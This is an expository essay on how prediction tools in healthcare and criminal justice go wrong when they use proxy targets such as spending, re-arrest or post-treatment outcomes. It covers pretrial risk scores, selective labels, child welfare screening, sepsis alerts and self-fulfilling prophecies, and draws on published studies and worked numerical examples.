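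The most direct regulation came in 2024, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The new rules (Federal Register, 2024) include a section on "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as software, as the law firm Crowell explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

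This duty starts from a tool's inputs, but the problem with the care management score was its target. The score used age and sex, so the duty might well apply to it, but a hospital that searched its software for racial variables would have found none. The Brookings essay recommends that regulators instead decide what information a tool should ideally provide, then test whether its scores match that ideal equally well for each group. They could do this without knowing the inputs.

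A federal court has since struck down gender identity provisions in the 2024 regulations. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remain in effect, so the section on decision tools appears to stand. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses a final rule that could matter more. It concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. Under the rule, HHS no longer treats *disparate impact* as discrimination. Disparate impact means that a practice applies the same standard to everyone but harms one group more, and the care management score is close to a textbook example. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may weaken the 2024 regulations too.

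In December 2023, HHS also finalized a disclosure rule that requires developers of predictive tools in certified health software to tell users about matters such as a tool's proper use and known risks, Healthcare Dive reported. A hospital that learns that a score predicts spending can at least ask whether spending is what it cares about. But the rule covers only tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), and HHS has proposed to remove the requirement. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the department cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

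The physician Yusuf Yeşil argues in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (2026) that looser certification forces health systems to develop their own ways to vet clinical AI. They could detect a mismatch between medical spending and medical need without the developer's help, because a hospital can repeat the main comparison from 2019 with only the scores and its own health records. Someone at the hospital would still have to think to compare the scores with something other than cost.

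## Re-arrest as a stand-in for crime

A court can't check a score for future crime the way a hospital can check a cost score against blood tests, because nobody keeps a record of the crimes that people got away with.

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and many of them see a risk score first. Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose development the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid for. It adds up points for a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and gives the judge up to three results:

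| Name of the result | What the record contains | What the court cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear (1 to 6) | A warrant after a missed court date | Flight |
| New criminal activity (1 to 6) | A new arrest | Crime |
| New violent criminal activity (yes or no) | A new arrest for a violent offense | Danger to others |

Studies count different records as "new criminal activity". *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a study of the tool in Utah, counted any arrest or citation for an offense that can lead to incarceration. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) counted only arrests that led to a jail booking. Both definitions leave out a shop robbery if the defendant gets away, and may include an arrest the police made by mistake.

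Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *It's COMPASlicated* that court rulings accept very few reasons for jailing someone before trial, chiefly preventing flight and violent crime. Risk scores cover a wider range of outcomes. An arrest for petty theft involves neither flight nor violence, but it can count as new criminal activity.

### Missing court is not the same as fleeing

Someone who misses the bus to the courthouse gets the same failure-to-appear label as someone who leaves the country, yet people often call the score based on that label a measure of "flight risk". According to surveys that Bao and colleagues cite, people miss court because of scheduling conflicts, work and trouble with transportation, all of which are related to race and class. The label also ignores every hearing that a defendant did attend.

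The reason a defendant might miss court affects what the court should do. Jail may be the only way to hold someone who plans to flee, but a text reminder or free childcare at the courthouse might be enough for a parent with an awkward work schedule.

Whether a warrant is issued also depends on the court. In Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon, the score ranked defendants less accurately in felony cases (AUC 0.587) than in misdemeanor cases (0.631). Lovins and Magnuson suggest that felony cases last longer, which gives people more hearings to miss, and that their outcome depends heavily on how tolerant the court is of absences. If they are right, the label partly measures the court's scheduling and leniency.

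### How well arrests measure violent crime

Most violent crimes do not lead to an arrest. Victims and witnesses reported about two in five violent victimizations to the American police in 2019, and the police make an arrest in about half of the assaults they know about. That implies an arrest for roughly one assault in five. The police also arrest some people wrongfully, even for the most serious crimes.

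These errors do not affect everyone equally. There is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses, which the police actively look for. Researchers who check risk scores for bias have therefore used arrests for violent crimes, where the police have less discretion. The racial makeup of people arrested for these crimes also roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys.

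Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether violent arrests deserve this trust. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police agencies in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. For each type of crime, they calculated how often the police arrested the offender:

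| Crime | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

In these data, arrest rates for Black and White offenders differed by an average of only 2 percentage points within states for murder and rape, and there was no significant difference after a statistical model adjusted for the circumstances of each crime. For robbery and assault, the police were more likely to arrest White offenders.

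Much of that difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But half of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender took place in Memphis, compared with 5 percent of those with a White offender, so the statewide arrest rates for the two groups differ by 20 percentage points. Detroit has a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

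Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places like Memphis. The police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Both may be true, and the data cannot separate either explanation from differences in how agencies record crimes.

The researchers also warn against summing up the role of race in one number. After adjustment, a White offender's odds of arrest were about 27 percent higher than a Black offender's for robbery and 3 to 4 percent higher for assaults. The estimates changed depending on which crimes they included. When the victim was Black, the association was weaker and sometimes reversed.

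Suppose one man in Memphis and another in Nashville each have a 50 percent chance of committing an assault that the police hear about. At the local arrest rates, the Memphis man has a 13 percent chance of a new arrest and the Nashville man has a 27 percent chance. If anything in their records distinguishes people in the two cities, a model trained on re-arrests will score the Memphis man as about half as risky. If nothing does, it will give both men a score in between, which is wrong for each of them even as a forecast of arrest. Arrest rates also differ between types of crime. Few rapes lead to an arrest, so a general re-arrest score will probably underestimate the danger from sex offenders.

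Data on robbery and assault may therefore make Black defendants look less dangerous than they are, while data on drug offenses may make them look more dangerous. A score that predicts any new arrest combines both errors, and arrest records alone can't show which is larger. A sensitivity analysis can show how much a conclusion would change under different error rates, but the analyst has to assume those rates.

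The study leaves out unreported crimes, and its 16 states do not represent the whole country. Still, it is strong evidence that even violent arrests measure violent crime unevenly, and that the unevenness is not always in the direction critics of risk scores expect.

### Comparing an algorithm with judges when half the evidence is missing

Courts have the same selective labels problem as banks. A defendant in jail can't commit a burglary or choose to miss a court date, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. This gap is easy to overlook in some data sets. In the Utah data, new criminal activity cannot occur in jail, so a man who spent the whole period there looks the same as one who was released and stayed out of trouble.

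The missing outcomes also affect what judges learn from experience. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that judges can see their mistakes only after lenient decisions. They may read in the newspaper about a dangerous person they released, but they never find out when they have jailed someone harmless.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a way to compare judges with an algorithm despite this problem. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, of whom 15.2 percent missed a court date and 25.8 percent were arrested again before their case ended. The researchers trained a model on the current charge, criminal record and age to predict missed court dates, because New York judges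 were supposed to consider only flight risk. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, so its main result about reducing crime in New York is about missed court dates.

The comparison relies on the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that, within a courthouse, it is close to random which judge hears a case. An invented example shows how it works. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants:

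1. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss one. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge has prevented three missed dates.
2. The algorithm now ranks the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk and picks the ten riskiest to jail. The court already knows what all 90 did.
3. If six of those ten missed a court date, the algorithm would have prevented twice as many missed dates as the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

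Nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the algorithm only ever jails people whom a judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues did this with real judges, using the most lenient fifth as the starting point:

| | Increase in share of defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, for the same fall | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
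| Algorithm, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

The stricter judges detained some lower-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. The second most lenient group could have made all of its additional detentions among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from there.

The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every release decision. The algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42 percent without more missed dates. This simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how often those people would have missed court from released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed people for good reasons that are not in the records, these estimates are too optimistic. The researchers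 report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons, but the leniency comparison is more convincing because it doesn't rely on estimates of missing outcomes.

Judges have information that the model lacks, such as how a defendant behaves in court, but it seems to have helped them very little. They released almost half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 56 percent of those released missed a court date, nearly four times the average. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges. Releasing people in the order this model predicted worked better than the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that the other factors that swayed the judges on the day were mostly noise.

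### What else a judge might care about

An algorithm can predict missed court dates better than judges do and still make worse decisions if the judges were also pursuing other goals, a problem known as omitted payoffs. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law limits what a judge may consider. They contrast bail with sentencing, where a judge also weighs deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody records. Even if a model predicted re-offending better than a sentencing judge, the judge's sentences would not necessarily be wrong.

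"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" tests in several ways whether judges were pursuing goals that the model's target left out. For example, judges might have tolerated missed court dates in order to prevent violence. The model trained on missed dates, however, would also have reduced every category of new crime, including violent crime. Every version of the model did better than the judges, but the choice of target still mattered a great deal. A model trained directly on violent crime was much better at preventing it, and could have cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57 percent without jailing more people.

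Judges might also have been trying to avoid racial disparities. The model did not use race, but criminal records correlate with it. The researchers found that a suitably designed ranking could reduce missed court dates, the jail population and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail together. They then repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, this time predicting either a missed court date or a new arrest. The gains were smaller but still large: either 19 percent fewer such events or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail.

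These tests rule out the most obvious alternative goals, but they can't check goals that nobody recorded. A judge may also want to avoid jailing a teenager or the only parent of a small child. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) treats this as a basic difficulty in its study of New York judges, because nobody knows a judge's preferences and a lenient decision could reflect sympathy instead of a bad prediction. Jailed defendants also lose their freedom and sometimes their jobs. A rule that jails far fewer people probably does less of this harm overall, though it could still jail people for whom jail is especially damaging.

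The tests also can't correct for using arrests to measure crime. The drop in violent crime that the paper reports is a drop in arrests for violent crime, and this measure favors the algorithm. Suppose two defendants are equally dangerous, but one lives in a neighborhood where the police solve few crimes. A model trained on arrests learns to recommend releasing that defendant, and the release looks like a success when no arrest follows. A judge who recognizes the danger and jails the same defendant seems to have jailed someone harmless. The main New York results mostly avoid this distortion because they measure missed court dates, which courts can detect without the police solving anything. But missing a court date isn't the kind of crime at issue, and in many cases the defendant hasn't fled.

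### Arrest records as a test bed for fairness

Computer scientists know arrest data mainly through COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. The ProPublica news investigation *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, it had labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones. Critics replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Later work proved that a score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups have different re-arrest rates.

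Both sides used re-arrest to determine whether a defendant had reoffended. But if the police missed some offenders, some defendants counted as wrongly labeled high-risk by COMPAS may have committed new crimes. Counting those crimes could change the disputed rates for both groups.

ProPublica published its data, which let fairness researchers test their methods on records of real defendants. The data set became perhaps the most widely used in the field, but it contained a clear mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had applied a two-year cutoff only to people who did not re-offend. The data set therefore included too many re-offenders and overstated the rate of re-offending.

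Bao and colleagues argue that correcting such mistakes would not make the file a neutral benchmark. COMPAS was used before trial, but the two-year follow-up includes arrests made after a case had closed. Some papers they reviewed treated a high-risk label as the outcome a defendant would prefer because the file codes it as "positive". Other papers count "granted bail" as a good outcome, although many defendants can't afford bail and stay in jail. Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use arrest data as a generic example when introducing a new fairness method. Such a test shows that the method equalizes some statistic about re-arrest, but readers may take it as a finding about justice.

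This advice is hard to follow for a researcher who has to compare a new method with older ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the objections but still uses COMPAS, because the method it improves on was tested on the same data. It warns readers that the data contain no reliable ground truth. I think that is a reasonable compromise for a single paper, but it shows how researchers can keep using a benchmark after its flaws are known.

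### Compared with what?

The best defense of these scores is that judges are flawed too. They also see a record of arrests rather than crimes, and may read more into it than a formula would. Bao and colleagues themselves quote the view that a tool should be judged by whether it produces more disparate outcomes than the status quo or other workable alternatives.

The size of the tools' advantage over people is less clear than the New York study suggests. In an experiment described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data and guessed who would re-offend within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS 65 percent. This comparison also counts an answer as right if it matches the arrest record.

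Randomized trials offer a fairer test. If a trial randomly selects which judges see a score, both groups of defendants face the same policing. Most crimes still don't lead to an arrest, but the share that do should be about the same in each group, so a large difference in arrests would probably reflect a difference in crime.

One such trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court officials called commissioners saw the PSA in a random half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the scores moved decisions modestly in the recommended direction. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, the share released without having to pay fell from 58 to 45 percent. Liu and colleagues describe the overall effect on decisions as negligible.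 Stricter treatment of high scorers and more lenient treatment of low scorers may have roughly cancelled out.

The scores did not improve outcomes. New arrests occurred in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and racial fairness also did not change significantly.

In Utah, Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges decided from paperwork, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the tool recommended. When it recommended release without cash bail, they agreed in about 20 percent of cases if they could not see the recommendation and 28 percent if they could. Combining the paper's figures for each type of decision gives a re-arrest rate of about 16 percent without the tool and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool therefore seems to have made judges somewhat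 more lenient without a clear increase in re-arrests. This benefited the people who avoided cash bail, though a trial of this size could miss a small increase in crime.

The tool has not become a better measure of danger in the meantime. Every jurisdiction uses the same points, and researchers check them against local warrants and arrests. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson examined 7,077 defendants assessed between June 2023 and December 2025. The share who got a warrant for missing court rose from 14.5 percent in the lowest-risk group to 43.2 percent in the highest, so more than half of the highest-risk group never got one. The overall AUC was 0.633.

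The county does not show judges the violence flag because other places had found it unreliable and said it flagged too many people. Violence is the most important danger under the law, but the county had the least confidence in predictions of it. Judges there use the other two scores only to decide how closely to monitor people after release, from no contact to a weekly phone call with an occasional visit. A forecast of missed court dates is much better suited to that decision than to one about jail, since a phone call can remind someone of a hearing.

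Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the scores had so little effect in Dane County. The PSA may have ranked defendants poorly there, or bail may hardly affect what people do. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. For the other 95 percent, even a perfect forecast of crime would not have helped the commissioners prevent it.

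## Outcomes after treatment as a stand-in for risk without it

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care helped so much that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia.

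Hospitals rarely record a death incorrectly, and the asthmatic patients really had died less often. But a hospital that used the forecast to decide whom to send home would have sent the asthmatic patients home, away from the care that had kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem only because they could read that model's rules. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read in the same way. They decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar rules undetected.

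### Two kinds of risk

The pneumonia models estimated E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome of patients with the same records X. The hospital needed E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome a patient would have had without treatment. The developers of the Allegheny tool called this expected outcome latent risk. "Treatment" can mean any intervention, such as a tutor or a visit from a child protection investigator.

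The recorded average mixes people who got the treatment with people who did not. If D is 1 for people who got it and 0 for the rest, then

E[Y | X] = P(D = 0 | X) × E[Y(0) | X, D = 0] + P(D = 1 | X) × E[Y(1) | X, D = 1]

In an invented example, a hospital has two groups of patients and has mostly treated the group in more danger:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without treatment | 40% | 15% |
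| Risk of death with treatment | 5% | 10% |
| Share of patients treated in the past | 90% | 20% |
| Risk of death in the records | 8.5% | 14% |

For group A, the recorded risk is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 percent. For group B, it is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 14 percent. Group A is at far higher risk without treatment, but a model trained on the records ranks group B as higher risk. More data won't help, because the recorded risks would still be 8.5 and 14 percent with a million patients.

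Suppose each group has 1,000 patients next year and the hospital can treat only 1,000 of them. If it follows the records and treats group B, 400 patients in group A and 100 in group B will die. If it treats group A instead, 50 patients in group A and 150 in group B will die. Following the records leads to 300 more deaths, even though the model's forecasts match the records perfectly.

### Estimating risk without treatment

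Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a study of whether language models make this mistake, set out two ways to estimate E[Y(0) | X] from the same records. The simpler way is to train only on people who did not get the treatment:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, D = 0] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

The first step assumes that untreated people have the same risk that treated people with the same records would have had without treatment. The second step holds because an untreated person's recorded outcome is their outcome without treatment. In group A, 100 of 1,000 past patients went untreated and 40 of those 100 died, which gives the correct 40 percent.

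The other way keeps everyone in the data but gives each person a weight w. Treated people get a weight of zero, and untreated people get 1 divided by the chance that someone with their records went untreated. The two chances cancel out:

E[wY | X] = P(D = 0 | X) × 1 / P(D = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, D = 0] = E[Y(0) | X]

In group A the chance of going untreated was 10 percent, so each untreated patient counts as ten. The 40 deaths become 400 out of 1,000, which is again 40 percent. In group B each untreated patient counts as 1.25, so the 120 deaths among 800 untreated patients become 150 out of 1,000, or 15 percent.

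Both methods give the same answer here, but they can differ when a model is too simple to fit every group well. The untreated patients include 800 people from group B and only 100 from group A, so a simple model trained on them would mostly fit group B. The weights restore each group to its real size, but the estimate for group A then depends heavily on 100 people, and a few unusual cases can change it a lot.

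Both methods need the same assumptions:

- A person's recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision that person actually received, and treating one person does not change what happens to another. A vaccine breaks the second part of this assumption, because it also protects the neighbors.
- The records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome without treatment. If doctors left 10 percent of group A untreated because those patients looked well, the true risk for the group is higher than 40 percent. No test on the data can rule this out.
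- Everyone the model will score had some chance of going untreated. If every asthmatic patient had gone to intensive care, the hospital would have had no records from which to learn what happens to asthmatic patients without it.

Zhang and Coston chose to study this problem partly because, unlike measurement error, it has a concrete remedy. Training on untreated patients takes one extra line of code, but the second assumption, that there is no confounding, is harder to satisfy.

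Risk without treatment also differs from the benefit of treatment. Group A happens to have both the higher risk and the larger benefit, but the hospital could not infer the larger benefit from even a perfect estimate of E[Y(0) | X].

### Child welfare calls without an investigation

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, tried this remedy on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. They trained one model on all calls and another only on calls that the county had screened out. The data for each call had over 1,000 variables, including the type of allegation and the call workers' ratings of risk and danger. This detail makes the assumption of no hidden reasons more believable than for a model that uses only a family's history, though a screener may still react to something in the caller's voice.

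Both models predicted re-referral, meaning whether somebody would report the child again within six months. Coston and colleagues could not use placement in foster care because their data recorded it only for children whom the county had investigated, a problem known as selective labels. A developer who wants to remove the effect of past investigations may therefore have to return to re-referral, the target that the county dropped in favor of placement.

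Testing such a model is harder than training it. In the two-group example, a model that gives the correct untreated risks of 40 and 15 percent does badly when compared with the records because it seems to overestimate group A's risk almost fivefold, while the model that reverses the ranking appears perfectly accurate. Testing only on untreated people avoids this problem but leaves out treated people, for whom a good estimate may matter most.

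Coston and colleagues instead estimated what would have happened to every case without an investigation, using a method known as *doubly robust* estimation. It starts with a model's predicted risk s(X) for each person, then adds the weighted errors that the model made on untreated people:

estimated risk = average of [ s(X) + w × (Y − s(X)) ]

Say the model wrongly predicts a 30 percent risk for group A, and this prediction is too low by an average of 10 percentage points among the 100 untreated patients. Each of them counts as ten, so together they represent the whole group, and adding their average error brings the estimate up to 40 percent. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the errors average out to zero, so the weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct if either the predictions or the weights are. But both can be wrong if a hidden reason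 influenced who got treated.

The researchers first tried this on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew the outcome both with and without treatment. The usual test against recorded outcomes favored the wrong model, and the doubly robust test came closest to the truth. On the real calls, the choice of test again decided the winner:

| What the predictions were compared with | Model that did better |
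|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | Trained on all calls |
| Recorded outcomes of screened-out calls | About equal |
| Estimated outcomes of all calls without an investigation | Trained on screened-out calls |

Nobody knows the true outcomes here, so Coston and colleagues looked for other evidence. Children whom the county later placed in foster care should on average have been at higher risk than children whose calls it screened out. The model trained on screened-out calls gave the placed children higher scores. The model trained on all calls gave them lower scores, and rated more of the screened-out cases as high-risk than of any other group. If the county had still investigated about half of its calls but used the model trained on all calls to choose them, it would have screened out nearly half of the children it later placed. With the other model, it would have screened out 27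 percent of them. In predicting placement, the model trained on all calls had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.62 for the other.

This check doesn't assume that there are no hidden reasons, so it usefully supplements the doubly robust test. But it assumes that the county's workers mostly placed the right children. An AUC of 0.62 is also modest, well below the 0.76 of the county's own placement model, which was trained to predict placement directly. The result is strong evidence that ignoring past investigations can ruin a model of re-referral, but much weaker evidence that the corrected model would be a good screening tool.

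The same problem affects tests of fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys get tutors, and every pupil with a tutor passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor seems to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flags pass with a tutor's help. In the Allegheny data, the model trained on screened-out calls looked poorly calibrated by race when the researchers compared it with the recorded outcomes, because the county had investigated Black families more often. It was well calibrated for both Black and White families when they compared it with the estimated outcomes without an investigation. The researchers also proved that equal error rates for recorded outcomes generally do not imply equal error rates for outcomes without treatment, and found that methods for equalizing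 error rates in the records can make the error rates for outcomes without treatment less equal.

### Hospital sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so many hospitals use software that scores every patient several times an hour and alerts staff when a score is high. A useful alert would identify patients who will develop sepsis if nobody treats them. The records can't show this directly, because doctors often treat patients before sepsis develops.

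No single test detects sepsis, so researchers construct the label from the records, usually in ways that depend on what the staff did. The common Sepsis-3 definition requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers count an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture (a lab test for microbes) and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is therefore labeled as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm even though it would be the most valuable kind.

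Different definitions of sepsis also pick out different patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Sepsis occurred in 2.9 percent of visits under Sepsis-3, 2.0 percent under a definition used for public health surveillance and 1.2 percent under one used for hospital quality reporting.

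The time on the label can be wrong too. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read about eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted the recorded onset an hour in advance would still, on average, be six hours later than the time clinicians would have started antibiotics.

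The best-known sepsis alert comes from Epic Systems, whose health records software many American hospitals use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alert's first version on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. Much of the dispute was about the label. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

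Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model told doctors anything they did not already know. One of its inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics, so a score could rise *because* a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan's academic hospital, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The researchers looked at 77,582 hospital stays and left out more and more of the later scores:

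| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of all these stays, so an alert that came before doctors began to act gave almost no information about whether a patient would develop sepsis.

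Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because less information is available about a patient early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs and other patient information but none of the doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the drop in Epic's model may therefore be due to the difficulty of early prediction, though its early predictions were still no better than chance.

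Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals retrain on their own patients and which performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 definition, and fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers used scores from before doctors had shown any suspicion. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign of suspicion, depending on the health system. So the criticism that the model only flags sepsis after doctors suspect it no longer holds for the current version, although more than 100 organizations were still using the old one in August 2025.

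Dutta and colleagues mostly agree. Their AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not drop when they left out scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Yet they write in their discussion that performance did not get significantly worse before doctors recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.75.

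False alarms are still a problem. When hospitals in the four systems set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Neither study tested whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model saves lives. It compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the model, and they consider it prone to bias.

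### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

The second version of the Epic model was sending alerts while Wong and colleagues tested it. An alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics, and those orders are part of what makes a case count as sepsis. The alert could therefore help make the model's prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but sepsis did not become more common in the records after the new version arrived. The AUC was about as high in the Massachusetts study, where staff could not see the scores, so the effect was probably small. Alerts can also make the model look less accurate, because a correct warning counts as a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis.

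In sepsis care, a high score leads to more treatment. The danger is greater when doctors withhold treatment from people with a poor forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer center that gives radiotherapy to all of its end-stage patients. Because the side effects are unpleasant, the center decides to reserve the treatment for patients who are likely to live longest. A model trained on the center's records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited and gives it to those who gain nothing.

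Suppose the center has 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20 to 40 percent for fast-growing tumors but does nothing for slow-growing ones:

| | Alive after six months, slow-growing | Alive after six months, fast-growing | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| With the model, only slow-growing treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

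Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the model splits patients into two groups, and the hospital then treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital acts on it. If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment harms neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment was helping the group that now goes without. How accurate the model was on past data makes no difference to either result.

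In this setting, a hospital can work out whether the model did harm from the change in AUC, but only if it also knows whom it treated before and whom it treats now:

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
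| Patients with a poor forecast | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a poor forecast | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers a hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, high-risk patients have fewer heart attacks, so their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that thought the lower AUC meant the model was failing might withdraw a model that was helping to save lives.

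The cancer center would have seen a warning sign if it had checked calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, because its model predicted 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20 percent of those patients survived. But good calibration does not show that a model helps patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to patients. Either the hospital treated everyone as before, or it changed the treatment only where the treatment has no effect.

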